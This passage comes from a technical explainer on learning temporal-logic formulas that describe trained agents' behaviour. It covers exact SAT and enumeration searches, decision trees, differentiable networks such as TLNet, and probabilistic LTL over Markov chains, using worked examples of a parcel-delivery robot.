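| 2 | ¬ | 1 | 1111 | 1111 | 1111 | 1101 |
| 3 | o | none | 0001 | 0010 | 1000 | 0001 |
| 4 | U | 2, 3 | 1111 | 1110 | 1000 | 0001 |
| 5 | X | 4 | 1110 | 1100 | 0000 | 0010 |

In the bottom row, the first digits are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the formula separates the traces. With three propositions and eight operators, this small puzzle already has 155 variables: 55 for labels, 20 for children and 80 for truth values.

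The search begins with n = 1 and raises n by one whenever the solver proves that there is no solution. It always ends because the patchwork formula described earlier always exists. When the solver first finds a solution, it has already proved that no smaller formula works.

Neider and Gavran's n differs slightly from formula size as defined earlier. They count every ¬ as a separate node, so X(¬w U o) has five nodes but size 4. They also count a repeated part only once.

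### Two shortest formulas, neither about the parcel

For the parcel robot, we can work out by hand where the search must stop. The comparison trace [∅, p, w, o] differs from the agent's trace [∅, p, ∅, o] only in the wet floor at the third step, so any formula that separates them must mention w. The other comparison trace, like the agent's, contains no wet floor, so the formula must also mention p or o.

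A formula of size 3 has two literals joined by a connective. If the connective is ∧, ∨ or →, the formula depends only on the first step, where the agent's trace and its wet counterpart agree, so it can't separate them. The remaining connective is U, and ¬w U o is the only "until" formula with two literals that accepts the agent's trace and rejects the wet one. But because the robot starts at the office in [o, ∅, p, ∅], the formula also accepts that trace, which it should reject. Therefore, no formula of size 3 separates the four traces.

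At size 4, exactly two formulas do, apart from reordering:

- ¬o ∧ G¬w: the robot does not start at the office and never touches wet floor.
- X(¬w U o): from the second step on, the robot keeps off wet floor until it reaches the office.

The second formula repairs ¬w U o by skipping the first step. The two formulas differ on other runs. A robot that never moves, [∅, ∅, ∅, ∅], satisfies the first and violates the second, while a robot that reaches the office and then drives through water, [∅, o, w, ∅], violates the first and satisfies the second. Neider and Gavran's node count does not break the tie, because ¬(o ∨ F w), equivalent to the first formula, also has five nodes. Their method does not rank formulas of minimal size, so the solver may return either. A user can ask for further solutions, but the intended formula, F(p ∧ F o) ∧ G¬w, has size 8 and comes after a great many others.

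The same thing happens in tests of these methods. Raha, Roy and colleagues (2021) observe in *A Scalable Anytime Algorithm for Learning Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic* that when researchers sort random traces by a known formula, a much smaller formula can often separate them.

Because the search looks for the smallest separating formula, the result includes only what the comparison traces make necessary. The wet floor had to appear because one comparison trace differed from an agent trace only in that respect. The extra comparison trace suggested earlier, [∅, ∅, ∅, o], does the same for the parcel, since it is the agent's first trace without the pickup. Every separating formula then has to mention p, and the search stops at size 6 at the latest, where it can find F(p ∧ (¬w U o)), which means that at some step the robot picks up the parcel and then stays dry until it reaches the office.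 This is close to the intended formula, although it allows wet floor before the pickup and after the delivery. Analysts can also choose new runs to distinguish between rival formulas.

### Enumerating formulas by size

Neider and Gavran's bound on the length of the SAT puzzle grows with the cube of n and the cube of the trace length. They tested the method on traces of length 10, and it frequently ran out of time on samples of more than about 2,000 traces. A StarCraft II game of 250 steps is 25 times as long as those traces, which multiplies the bound for each trace by up to 15,625.

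Bathie and colleagues describe an algorithm by Valizadeh, Fijalkow and Berger that instead builds the formulas directly, from small to large. It starts with the propositions and applies operators to smaller formulas to make larger ones. For every formula, it stores the same strings of digits as in the table above. A computer can calculate a new string from the old ones in a few operations. For X, it only shifts the digits one place to the left.

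An exact search is difficult because there are so many formulas. With the parcel robot's six literals and the operators X, F, G, U, ∧ and ∨, there are 1,134 formulas of size 4 and about 7.9 million of size 8 (counting a ∧ b and b ∧ a separately). The algorithm saves work by merging formulas that have the same digits on every trace. For example, G p, p ∧ o and w ∧ p are false at every step of the four parcel traces, so it keeps only one of them. Discarding the others is safe because replacing one with another inside a larger formula doesn't change the larger formula's digits. But longer and more numerous traces take more memory and make matching formulas rarer. Bathie and colleagues put the practical limit not far beyond size 8.

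### Combining partial formulas

Larger formulas are often conjunctions or disjunctions of smaller ones that each solve part of the problem, as in F(p ∧ F o) ∧ G¬w. Neider and Gavran therefore designed a second algorithm that runs the SAT solver on a few traces at a time and combines the resulting formulas in a decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no questions. With the best settings, it finished all 192 of their test samples. The combined formulas were on average 1.41 times as large as those from the exact search, though about 70% were the same size.

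Raha and colleagues treat the combination as a version of the set cover problem, in which one has to cover a collection of items with as few of the available sets as possible. Here each formula corresponds to the set of traces it accepts, and the goal is to combine these sets with "and" and "or" until exactly the agent's traces remain. Their tool, Scarlet, first generates formulas that list conditions in a fixed order, such as F(p ∧ F o), and the corresponding formulas with G. It gives each one the score

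number of traces classified correctly / (√size + 1)

and combines the five best with all the others. It reports a separating formula as soon as it has one, then looks for smaller ones until time runs out. On 256 samples with a limit of 15 minutes, Scarlet timed out on 13 and Neider and Gavran's SAT tool on 85. Even when it timed out, Scarlet had already found a formula. In return, it gives up the guarantee of minimal size and some of the logic. It has no U, so it cannot find X(¬w U o), and it cannot place F inside G, as in "whenever the battery is low, the robot eventually recharges".

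Bathie and colleagues' tool, Bolt, enumerates formulas of the full logic up to size 8, then switches to set cover. After the switch, all that matters is whether a formula accepts each whole trace, so Bolt can merge all formulas that accept the same traces. In a sample of 780 tasks, this left on average less than a third as many formulas. Bolt also tends to discard a formula if another that is no larger classifies at least the same traces correctly. If the search for a combination goes too deep, Bolt splits either the agent's traces or the comparison traces in half, solves each half and joins the answers. This always produces a separating formula if the enumerated formulas can be combined into one, but not necessarily the smallest.

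In the parcel example, F(p ∧ F o) and ¬o accept the same three of the four traces. A program that takes these shortcuts, comparing formulas only by their verdicts and size, will keep the shorter ¬o and drop the formula about delivery. Scarlet's score also ranks ¬o higher, at 3/2 = 1.5 compared with 3/(√5 + 1) ≈ 0.93 for F(p ∧ F o).

Bolt solved 14,374 of 15,595 tasks with a limit of one minute each, and Scarlet solved 11,468. Bolt was more than 100 times as fast on over 70% of the benchmarks, and its formulas were the same size or smaller in 98% of cases. An algorithm for graphics processors, which handles only traces shorter than 64 steps, solved 10,948 of the 11,038 tasks it could accept, compared with Bolt's 10,259. Bathie and colleagues generated the tasks from formulas, mostly with between 5 and 100 traces on each side and at most 64 steps per trace, so the results do not extend to thousands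 of StarCraft II games. The benchmark also measures only speed and size, so a tool that returned ¬o ∧ G¬w for the parcel robot would get a perfect score.

### Why no method is fast on every input

Bordais, Neider and Roy (2023), in *Learning Temporal Properties is NP-hard*, proved that a method that could always decide quickly whether a separating formula of a given size exists could also solve SAT puzzles quickly. Nobody has found a fast general method for those, and unless P = NP there is none. The proof translates any SAT puzzle into a set of traces. One of their examples has three yes-or-no variables and three conditions:

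x₁, and (x₂ or not x₃ or not x₁), and (not x₂ or x₃).

Each of the three variables becomes two propositions, one for "yes" and one for "no". Each condition becomes a positive trace that repeats a single step forever, and the propositions listed in the condition are true at that step. Each variable also gets a positive trace in which both of its propositions are true. In the only negative trace, no proposition is ever true. The problem is to decide whether a formula with at most five nodes separates the positive traces from the negative one. Setting all three variables to "yes" solves the puzzle, and the corresponding formula, x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₃, has five nodes and separates the traces. The long part of the proof shows the converse, that any separating formula within the limit yields a solution to the puzzle.

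Nothing changes over time in these traces. The difficulty comes entirely from choosing the right propositions, so a large vocabulary, such as the 51 features of the StarCraft II study, can make the search hard even when the order of events doesn't matter. For finite traces, Fijalkow and Lagarde had already proved similar results for several restricted versions of the logic, so dropping some operators does not remove the problem. These are worst-case results, and solvers do find small formulas over small vocabularies. For anything larger, an analyst has to give up the guarantee of minimal size, restrict the logic or accept that the search may end with no answer.

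### Tolerating errors

An exact search has to account for every trace. If a faulty sensor reports water in one run out of a thousand, G¬w is false of the agent, and the search will add a clause for that run. *Learning Linear Temporal Properties from Noisy Data* (Gaglione, Neider and colleagues, 2021) avoids this with a MaxSAT solver, which must satisfy every hard constraint and maximizes the total weight of the soft constraints it satisfies. The rules about the graph and the meaning of the operators are hard constraints. The required verdict on each trace is a soft constraint, with a weight of one divided by the number of traces. The search raises n until the satisfied weight reaches 1 − κ, where κ is the share of errors the user tolerates.

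Raha and colleagues build the same kind of threshold into Scarlet. In their tests, Scarlet was faster than the MaxSAT tool at thresholds of 1%, 5% and 10%.

The threshold shortens formulas whether or not the data contain errors. With κ = 0.25, a formula may misclassify one of the four parcel traces, so the search stops at size 1 with a formula such as p. This formula means that the robot picks up the parcel at the first step, which is true of only one of the agent's two runs.

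The labels on a trained agent's runs are rarely wrong, because the analyst knows which program produced each run. The threshold is more useful for habits that the agent occasionally breaks. But formulas with explicit probabilities, which one can mine from a Markov chain, describe such habits more directly.

### Telling the search what to look for

Because the solver treats the formula's structure as a set of variables, a user can add constraints on that structure. *Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) presents ATLAS, a tool built to support such constraints. In one example, two processes in a program take turns to use a shared resource. From a trace of correct behaviour, an unconstrained search may return the formula "process 0 is at its first line". Every trace starts that way, so more traces may not help. Zhang and colleagues asked for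 a formula of the form G φ, with no temporal operators inside φ and as many mentions as possible of the lines where a process uses the resource. ATLAS then found that the two processes never use it at the same time.

Zhang and colleagues tested ATLAS on 138 problems of this kind, with a limit of three minutes each. It found an expected formula for 113. Neider and Gavran's tool, which had to list solutions in turn until it reached an expected one, succeeded on 35. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they constructed the use cases to show off the constraints, which may favour ATLAS, and they also knew what a good answer looked like.

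An analyst of a trained agent usually doesn't know in advance what the formula should say, and a loose constraint may achieve little. For example, the analyst could require the parcel robot's formula to mention p. Neither formula of size 4 does, but at size 5 the search can return X X(¬p ∧ ¬w), which means that at the third step the robot neither picks up a parcel nor stands on wet floor. This formula separates the four traces but is no more informative than the two of size 4. To set a constraint strict enough to guarantee a formula about delivery, the analyst would have to assume much of what they wanted to find out.

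### Learning from the agent's traces alone

Without comparison traces, a search for the smallest formula returns only "true". Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*, therefore look for a *tight* formula, meaning that it fits all the agent's traces and no strictly stronger formula up to a chosen size also fits them. Without the size limit, the tightest formula would just list the recorded traces.

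The algorithms create the missing comparison traces as they go. The search starts from "true" and uses a solver to find another formula that fits. If the new formula is strictly stronger than the current one, it replaces it, and a trace that only the old formula accepts becomes a negative example. If the new formula accepts a trace that the current one rejects, that trace becomes a negative example and eliminates the new formula. The search ends when no candidates remain.

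The tightest formula is seldom unique. For the parcel robot's two runs and a size limit of 2, F p, F o and G¬w are all as tight as possible, since none of them implies another. A limit of 9 or more also allows F(p ∧ X X o) ∧ G¬w, which fits because the robot happens to reach the office exactly two steps after the pickup in both runs. This formula is strictly stronger than the intended one, which has size 8, so a search for the tightest formula will never return the intended one. Searching for the smallest formula does not find it either, because the result leaves out the parcel.

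Roy and colleagues tested two algorithms on 12 common patterns, with 10,000 traces generated from each. The better one found a formula at least as specific as the original for five patterns and the other for three. As a shortcut, the better one compared formulas only on traces of up to eight steps, so it no longer guarantees tightness.

They also mined 10,000 traces of a simulated drone. According to one formula, the drone either glides throughout a flight or never glides. According to another, whenever its yaw angle (the direction it points in) changes, its roll angle (sideways tilt) changes too. The second formula may describe the controller, or it may describe any aircraft that tilts to turn. Traces of the same drone under a different controller could show which, but a method that uses only positive traces doesn't include them.

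## How do decision trees and neural networks learn formulas from continuous signals?

An exact search starts from traces in which every proposition is already true or false. For a continuous signal, such as the parcel robot's distance d from the nearest wet patch, somebody would first have to decide which distances count as "near". A search over signal temporal logic formulas can instead fit the threshold and the time window to the data, but it can't list every candidate formula because there are infinitely many thresholds. Methods for signals therefore combine small adjustable tests and set their thresholds and time windows by numerical optimisation.

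### Growing a tree of tests

*A Decision Tree Approach to Data Classification using Signal Temporal Logic* (Bombara, Vasile and colleagues, 2016) arranges such tests in a decision tree. The simpler tests apply F or G, over a time window, to the statement that one signal is above (or below) a threshold. A richer set of tests nests two operators. For instance, F[0,30] G[0,5](d > 0.5) means that at some time in the first 30 seconds the robot begins a five-second stretch more than half a metre from any wet patch. Runs that pass a test go down the left branch, and the others go down the right.

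With n signals there are 4n simple shapes (F or G, above or below, for each signal), and each has three numbers to set. The algorithm optimises the numbers for every shape and keeps the test that best separates the two kinds of run. A common measure of separation is *information gain*, the reduction in entropy. If a share p of the runs at a node come from the agent, the entropy there is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

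which is 1 bit for an even mixture and 0 if all the runs are of one kind. Suppose that 10 agent runs and 10 random runs reach a node, and that a test is true of 9 of the agent's and 3 of the random ones.

| Runs | Agent | Random | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 10 | 10 | 1.00 |
| Pass | 9 | 3 | 0.81 |
| Fail | 1 | 7 | 0.54 |

The passing side holds 12 of the 20 runs and the failing side 8, so

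gain = 1 − (12/20)(0.81) − (8/20)(0.54) ≈ 0.30 bits.

A perfect test would gain 1 bit, and a test that both kinds of run pass equally often would gain nothing.

The gain depends only on how many runs fall on each side of the threshold, so moving the threshold from 0.50 to 0.51 usually leaves it unchanged, and an optimiser can't determine which direction to move. Bombara and colleagues therefore also define a version that weights each run by its robustness, so that runs near the threshold count for little. They expected this to place thresholds well away from both groups, but left the comparison with plain counts for later. *Offline and Online Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Formulae Using Decision Trees* (Bombara and Belta, 2021) uses plain counts with a better optimiser, which cut the training time on one dataset from 16 minutes to 35 seconds.

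The algorithm then treats each branch as a new problem with fewer runs. It stops when nearly all the runs in a node are of one kind or the tree reaches a chosen depth.

### Reading the tree as a formula

Every path that ends in the verdict "agent" becomes a conjunction of the tests along it, with ¬ in front of each failed test. Joining these conjunctions with "or" gives a single formula. In the example, call the first test A, and suppose that a second test B, applied to the 12 runs that passed, is true of the nine agent runs and false of the three random ones. The formula A ∧ B then misclassifies only one of the 20 runs, the agent run that failed A. A third test C can rescue it:

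(A ∧ B) ∨ (¬A ∧ C).

This formula is right about all 20 runs, but half of it exists for the sake of one.

Bombara and colleagues tried the method on 2,000 simulated voyages. In half of them, normal ships headed straight for a harbour. In the others, ships either veered towards an island or approached other vessels in a passage and turned back to sea. One learned formula has five tests, and Bombara and colleagues interpret its main part to mean that normal ships are in the harbour area for the last 100 seconds and do not approach the island. A smaller branch accepts normal ships whose records stop just after the passage, which is hard to see in a plot of the data. The method misclassified 0.7% of the held-out voyages, or 0.4% with the simpler set of tests.

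Deep branches can also fit noise. Bombara and Belta therefore prune finished trees by adding a penalty for each leaf to the share of misclassified runs, which yields a series of ever smaller trees, and then choosing among these on separate data. They demonstrate this on simulated runs of an engine's fuel controller, half of them with faulty sensors. The full tree gave a formula with five tests, which misclassified 0.42% of the training runs and 2.50% of the test runs. Pruning reduced it to

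G[47.7,59.7](x₁ > 0.285) ∧ G[8.45,59.5](x₁ < 0.937),

where x₁ is the reading of an exhaust sensor. This formula was worse on the training runs (2.50%) and better on the test runs (1.67%). With 240 test runs, the improvement is a drop from six errors to four, which could easily be chance. The pruned formula is far easier to read, though, and apparently no less accurate.

### Optimising the whole tree at once

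A decision tree that grows one test at a time can miss tests that are useful only in combination. Suppose the trained robot drives slowly with a parcel and fast without one, the comparison robot does the opposite, and each carries a parcel in half its runs. Then "carries a parcel" and "drives slowly" are each true in half of each robot's runs. Either test alone has an information gain of 0 bits, which gives the algorithm no basis for choosing it, even though the two together separate the robots perfectly.

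Bombara and Belta's results show a milder form of this. On the ship data, the single test chosen by information gain misclassified 23% of the training voyages, while the one chosen by a measure that counts errors directly misclassified 19%. With trees three levels deep, information gain had the lower error rate, 0.8% against 1.3%, because its first test, though less accurate, split the voyages in a way that made the later tests more effective.

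Liang, Cardona and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Signal Temporal Logic Decision Trees for Classification*, choose all the tests together. They write the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, in which a solver maximises a linear objective and some variables must be whole numbers. The user fixes the maximum depth, and the solver determines whether each possible node carries a test or a final label, as well as the shape, window and threshold of each test. They model each run as a unit of flow from the top of the tree to an exit. A run can enter only if its path ends in the correct label, so maximising the flow maximises the number of correctly classified runs.

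The problem is linear because changing the threshold only shifts the robustness. For F[1,5](x ≥ c), the robustness is the largest value of x in the window minus c, so a program can calculate that largest value in advance for each run and window. The ship records have 61 steps, which gives 1,891 windows. Liang and colleagues also drop all tests with G, because F(x ≥ c) is the negation of G(x < c) and a tree uses both outcomes of each test.

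Their formula for normal ships needs only two tests:

G[13,59](y > 23.168) ∧ G[50,59](x < 25.483).

Under the formula, a normal ship keeps clear of the island from step 13 on and is in the harbour area from step 50 on. Liang and colleagues paraphrase the second condition as ships that "eventually enter the harbor" between 50 and 59 seconds, but a ship that arrived at step 55 would violate the formula. The method classified the ships more accurately than the one in *Classification of Time-Series Data Using Boosted Decision Trees* (Aasi, Vasile and colleagues, 2021), which combines several small trees. On two other datasets it reached 100%. The optimiser directly maximises these two scores, so they measure the fit to the data it was given. The tree is also optimal only for that data, meaning that no tree of the same depth, built from the same tests, classifies more of the given runs correctly.

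### Making the logic differentiable

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which changes every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces a loss. Robustness is awkward for this. Since G takes a minimum and F a maximum, a single step determines the score, and no gradient reaches the others. Neural methods therefore replace the maximum with a weighted average that favours large values. For scores r₁, …, rₙ, a common choice is

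Σ rᵢ e^(βrᵢ) / Σ e^(βrᵢ).

As β grows, this approaches the true maximum, but the gradient again concentrates on one step. Reversing the signs gives the corresponding minimum.

The average can have the wrong sign. Li, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *TLINet*, give an example with the formula F[1,4](s > 1) and a signal whose values at steps 1 to 4 are 1.1, 0.9, 0 and −1. The formula is true, because the signal exceeds 1 at step 1. The scores are 0.1, −0.1, −1 and −2, so the robustness is 0.1. With β = 1, the weights are 0.440, 0.360, 0.146 and 0.054, and the smooth version is

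0.044 − 0.036 − 0.146 − 0.108 = −0.246.

A network using this average would count the signal as a violation. Li and colleagues instead divide the scores by the size of the largest score before computing the weights. The weights become 0.88, 0.12 and practically zero for the rest, and the result is 0.076. They prove that with suitable constants this version always has the correct sign.

The neural network TLINet also learns the structure of the formula. One parameter sets the probability that an operator is F rather than G, and others set the ends of its time window. Each smaller formula has a probability of being included in an "and" or an "or". Penalties push these probabilities towards 0 or 1 and reduce the number of parts included, so a user can read an ordinary STL formula off the trained network. *From High-Level Communication Requirements to KPIs via Conformal Signal Temporal Logic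 Learning* (2026) uses TLINet as a component in work on communication networks, and *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026) trains it with a smooth loss in place of the number of misclassified runs. *GradSTL* (2025) presents a formally verified implementation of differentiable STL robustness, because earlier implementations covered only part of the language or made assumptions such as evenly spaced measurements.

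### TLNet: a network for explaining robot policies

The ships and engines above were test cases for classification. Yuasa, Sreenivas and Tran (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Generation of Explanations for Robot Policies with Weighted Signal Temporal Logic*, apply neural learning to trained policies. Their network, TLNet, produces formulas with a fixed outline:

0.5 F[task] ∧ 0.5 G[constraint].

The task and the constraint each combine weighted propositions with "and" and "or". For example, G[0.30 a ∨ 0.70 b] means that at every step a or b is true, and that b counts for more than a in the robustness. The 0.5 weights give the task and the constraint equal importance.

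TLNet learns less of the formula than a decision tree or TLINet does. The user supplies the propositions, most of which compare a distance with a fixed threshold, and both operators always cover the whole run. TLNet learns only the weights, of which there are 256 for eight propositions. The outline also cannot place one F inside another, so TLNet cannot express the order of events in F(p ∧ F o), which describes the parcel robot's delivery. It could at most find that the robot eventually reaches the office and is never on wet floor.

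Yuasa and colleagues simplify the formula in three ways:

- Before training, a filter removes propositions that behave alike in both sets of runs. For each set, it computes the shares of runs in which the proposition is true always, sometimes and never. If the cosine similarity of the two lists of shares is at least 0.99, the proposition goes.
- During training, penalties discourage the network from using a proposition in both the task and the constraint, or in several "or" groups of the same clause.
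- After training, the program deletes the smallest weight, trains again and repeats this for up to 34 rounds. It stops early if only one weight remains in the task or the constraint, so that neither disappears.

The filter checks each proposition separately and ignores the step at which it is true. In the four parcel traces from the beginning, both robots pick up the parcel at some step and are at the office at some step. Since p and o are equally common in both sets, the filter would delete them and keep only the proposition for the wet floor.

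In a test on one policy, each of the three steps helped. Without the pruning, accuracy fell from 0.95 to 0.78. Without the filter, training runs agreed less often on the formula. Yuasa and colleagues also replaced the random agent with one that always takes the trained policy's least likely action. The measures hardly changed, which suggests that for this policy the result did not depend on one particular kind of bad behaviour.

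### The experiment and its measures

Yuasa and colleagues explained seven policies in three simulated environments. Five of the policies control a blue agent that plays capture-the-flag on a grid. It tries to reach the red flag while a red opponent attacks, patrols or goes for the blue flag. In the second environment, a robot arm pushes a block to a target without disturbing an obstacle. In the third, a wheeled robot drives to a goal while avoiding a chaser. The vocabularies have eight or ten propositions. Yuasa and colleagues included some that are irrelevant to the task to test whether the methods would discard them.

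For each policy they recorded 500 runs, along with 500 runs of a random walk, and held back a fifth of the runs for testing. They compared TLNet with Bombara and Belta's decision trees and with two earlier networks, STONE and NN-TLI, which they rebuilt on TLNet's architecture. STONE keeps only the three or five largest weights, while NN-TLI removes weights when doing so does not reduce accuracy. They trained each method ten times with different random seeds.

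Besides accuracy, they define three measures. Each is an average over the two expected clauses, the task and the constraint, and a missing clause scores zero.

*Conciseness* is 1/m for a clause with m propositions. *Consistency*, which ignores the weights, is the share of the ten seeds that produced the most common version of a clause, divided by the number of different versions. For the wheeled robot, seven of the ten seeds gave the same formula. If the task clause never varied and the other three seeds agreed on a different constraint clause, consistency averaged over the two clauses would be (1 + 0.7/2)/2 = 0.675, which fits the reported 0.68. *Strictness* is 1/(P − C + D), where P is the number of propositions that could appear, C is the number of "ands" in the clause and D is the number of "ors".

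The strictness score counts only connectives, so "always at the office" and "eventually at the office" get the same score, even though the first is a far stronger statement.

The published numbers do not quite follow these definitions. TLNet's formula for the robot arm has one proposition in the task and two in the constraint, so its conciseness should be (1 + 1/2)/2 = 0.75. The reported value is 0.42, which matches using 1/(m + 1) for each clause. The measures also favour TLNet's design, because its pruning protects both clauses, whereas a method that finds only one can get at most half the maximum score, however good that clause is.

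### Equal accuracy, different formulas

Accuracy ranged from 0.87 to 0.99 across the policies, but for any one policy the methods differed by at most 0.03. The formulas differed much more. The table gives the most frequent formula for four of the policies, in words and without weights, with accuracies in the order of the columns.

| Policy | TLNet | STONE, three weights | Decision tree | Accuracy |
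|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag game, opponent patrols | eventually at red flag; always at red flag or opponent outside blue territory | eventually opponent defeated | always in own territory and away from red flag | 0.95, 0.94, 0.95 |
| Flag game, opponent mixes tactics | eventually at red flag; always at red flag or opponent away from blue flag | eventually in own territory | eventually away from red flag or from opponent; always at red flag | 0.87, 0.88, 0.89 |
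| Arm pushes block | eventually block at target; always gripper at block or block at target | always block at target | always gripper away from obstacle | 0.99, 0.97, 0.99 |
| Robot drives to goal | eventually at goal; always away from chaser | eventually at goal | eventually at goal, chaser or hazard | 0.97, 0.96, 0.98 |

The goal of the flag game is to reach the red flag. Only TLNet produced formulas that describe this task for all five flag policies. For the patrolling opponent, STONE's formula described defeating the opponent instead, and the decision tree's formula described an agent that stays at home. NN-TLI's formulas often included the right task but made it hard to pick out, and one of them mentions propositions 14 times. Accuracy here measures only whether a formula distinguishes the trained agent from a random walk, and all of these formulas do.

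TLNet scored highest on conciseness and strictness in nearly every case, but the decision tree was more consistent for four of the seven policies. The tree gave the same formula for all ten seeds for each policy, and its consistency score fell only when clauses were missing. For three of the flag policies, TLNet's consistency was below 0.5. A method that always found the same task would score above 0.5 however it handled the constraint, so TLNet's task also varied between seeds for these three policies.

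The tree's conciseness scores for the flag game also seem to be shifted by one row in the table. For example, the table reports 0.50 for the patrolling opponent, but a formula with a single clause cannot score that high under the rule the other scores follow. When recalculated from the formulas, the tree's scores are 0.50 against the attacking opponent and 0.42 against the mixed one, better than TLNet's 0.39 in both cases.

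### When "always" means "mostly"

STONE's formula for the robot arm, "always block at target", has an accuracy of 0.97, but it cannot be true of any run in which the arm has to push the block to the target. Read literally, it would reject all the trained runs along with the random ones and be right about half the time.

The smooth minimum explains how this could happen. TLNet and the networks rebuilt on it use the kind of weighted average that Li and colleagues showed to be unreliable, with β = 2 and scores scaled to lie between −1 and 1. Suppose the block scores −0.5 for the first 10 of 201 steps, while it is away from the target, and 1 for the remaining 191. The true minimum is −0.5, but the smooth minimum is about 0.23, so "always at target" counts as satisfied. "Eventually" has the opposite error. A robot that scores 1 at one step and −0.5 at the other 200 gets about −0.36, as if it had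 never reached its goal.

Yuasa and colleagues note that a larger β follows the true minimum and maximum more closely but makes training less stable. As a result, the network's "always" means something closer to "most of the time". TLNet's constraint for the robot arm probably has to be read the same way, since the gripper has to travel to the block before touching it.

### The missing obstacle

The robot arm was supposed to avoid the obstacle, but the formula TLNet found for this policy does not mention it. TLNet found the same formula with all ten seeds, for a consistency of 1.00. Yuasa and colleagues suggest that the gripper touched the obstacle too rarely in the recorded runs. If so, avoiding the obstacle would not distinguish the trained policy from the random walk.

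The filter could make this worse. If the trained arm never touches the obstacle and the random one touches it in at most 12% of its runs, the cosine similarity is above 0.99 and the filter removes the proposition before training starts. It would also remove a safety rule that random behaviour seldom violates.

But the decision tree's formula for this policy is the missing rule, that the gripper always stays away from the obstacle, and its accuracy is 0.99. There are as many random runs as trained ones, so a formula can be that accurate only if nearly every random run violates it. This contradicts the explanation that contact was rare. The tree may have fitted its own threshold, so that "away from the obstacle" meant a greater distance than in TLNet's vocabulary. That would also explain "always at red flag" in the flag game, which an agent that starts elsewhere can satisfy only if "at" covers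 a large part of the map.

### Two rewards, one formula

Two of the flag policies faced the same opponent, which heads for the blue flag, but learned from different rewards. Both received 1 for capturing the flag and lost 1 for being captured, with a small penalty for each step. One policy also received 0.5 for killing the opponent, and the other received nothing for it. TLNet's most frequent formulas for the two have the same task, "eventually at red flag", and the same constraint with almost the same weights:

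- with the kill reward: G[0.30 at red flag ∨ 0.70 opponent away from blue flag]
- without it: G[0.31 at red flag ∨ 0.69 opponent away from blue flag]

Yuasa and colleagues take this as evidence that TLNet is robust to minor differences in reward. They argue that the best strategy is the same in both cases because the blue agent has to stop the opponent before it can safely go for the red flag, so killing the opponent is useful even without a reward for it. On this view, the method correctly described the agents' behavior, which the difference in reward did not affect.

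The result also shows that the formula does not identify the reward, because it does not reveal whether training rewarded the agent for killing. The two policies may differ in ways the formula leaves out. The vocabulary includes a proposition for the opponent's defeat, but neither formula uses it, and Yuasa and colleagues do not report how often each policy kills.

They do draw conclusions from the weights in another comparison. Against an opponent that goes for the blue flag less aggressively, the weight on keeping the opponent away from the flag is 0.56 instead of 0.70, which they interpret as a less defensive strategy. This is plausible, but the comparison uses only the most frequent formula for each policy. Against the more aggressive opponent, four of the ten seeds produced a different formula for the same policy. Showing that a gap of 0.14 reflects a difference in strategy would require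 knowing how much the weights vary from seed to seed, which the consistency measure can't show because it ignores weights.

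## How can one describe an agent that acts differently from run to run?

TLNet's use of a smooth minimum unintentionally made "always" mean "most of the time" in its formulas. For many agents, that is the accurate description. A policy may pick its actions partly at random, or its environment may be unpredictable, as when a robot crosses a slippery floor. The same robot may then stay dry in one run and drive through water in the next. Plain LTL can only express whether a given run satisfies a formula.

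### Where "always" breaks down

Suppose a robot keeps off wet floor with probability 0.95 at each step, independently of the other steps. It stays dry through a run of 10 steps with probability of about 0.60, and through a run of 50 steps with probability of about 0.08. The formula G¬w is therefore true of only some of the robot's runs, and that share falls as the runs get longer.

Suppose that one robot stays dry in 95% of its runs and another in 60%. No separating formula can express this large difference, because both robots produce dry runs and wet runs, and once the same trace appears in both sets, any formula that accepts one copy also accepts the other. Tolerating errors doesn't help much. With 100 runs from each robot, G¬w misclassifies 5 runs of the first and 60 of the second, so the analyst would have to tolerate an error rate of 32.5%, at which many irrelevant formulas would also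 fit.

The soft "always" of the StarCraft II study counts steps within one run, which is different from counting runs. A robot that is dry at 95% of the steps in every run gets wet in every run, while a robot that stays dry throughout 95% of its runs gets wet in only 5% of them. Describing the second robot requires a statement about its distribution over runs, meaning all the runs it could produce and their probabilities. No single run can satisfy or violate such a statement.

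Faulty records are a separate problem, since better sensors would fix them without making the agent act more consistently. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (2026) assumes that each run had one true trace and that the observer may have recorded some entries wrongly, so it also considers traces that differ from the record in a few entries.

### Markov chains and probabilistic LTL

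A *Markov chain* is a set of states with a probability for each move from one state to another, where the probabilities depend only on the current state. To build one for a trained agent, an analyst starts with a model of the environment that gives the probability of each outcome of each action. The policy then determines the action in every state, which leaves only the probabilities of moving from one state to another.

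For example, suppose the parcel robot is in a corridor beside a puddle. At each step it reaches the office with probability 0.7, stays where it is with probability 0.2 and skids into the puddle with probability 0.1. The office is its last stop. Let x be the probability that it never gets wet. If it stays where it is, it faces the same situation again, so

x = 0.7 + 0.2x, which gives x = 0.7/0.8 = 0.875.

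A second policy drives closer to the puddle, and its probabilities are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. It stays dry with probability 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. Both numbers are exact and were calculated without recording any runs.

*Probabilistic LTL* puts a threshold on such a probability. The formula P>0.75[G¬w] means that the agent satisfies G¬w with probability above 0.75, which is true of the first policy and false of the second. The formula inside the brackets is ordinary LTL, applied here to infinite runs. G F o therefore has its original meaning again, that the robot is at the office infinitely often, and F G o means that from some point on it is always there.

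Putting "and" inside the square brackets makes a stronger claim than putting it outside. P>0.9[F(p ∧ F o)] ∧ P>0.9[G¬w] means that the robot delivers in more than 90% of runs and stays dry in more than 90%. The failures may occur in different runs, so this formula guarantees only that the robot does both in more than 80% of runs. P>0.9[F(p ∧ F o) ∧ G¬w] means that it does both in more than 90%.

### How PriTL finds a formula

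Roy, Pote, Parker and Kwiatkowska built PriTL, a tool that learns probabilistic formulas from two sets of Markov chains, one positive and one negative, instead of two sets of traces. Each chain represents one policy acting in the environment. PriTL outputs a formula that is true of every positive chain and false of every negative one.

PriTL first lists LTL formulas in order of size, leaving out those that simplify to a shorter one, such as F F p. With three propositions there are six literals, and putting X, F or G in front of each gives 18 more formulas, for a total of 24 up to size 2. There are 186 up to size 3. In the experiments, PriTL nested temporal operators at most two deep.

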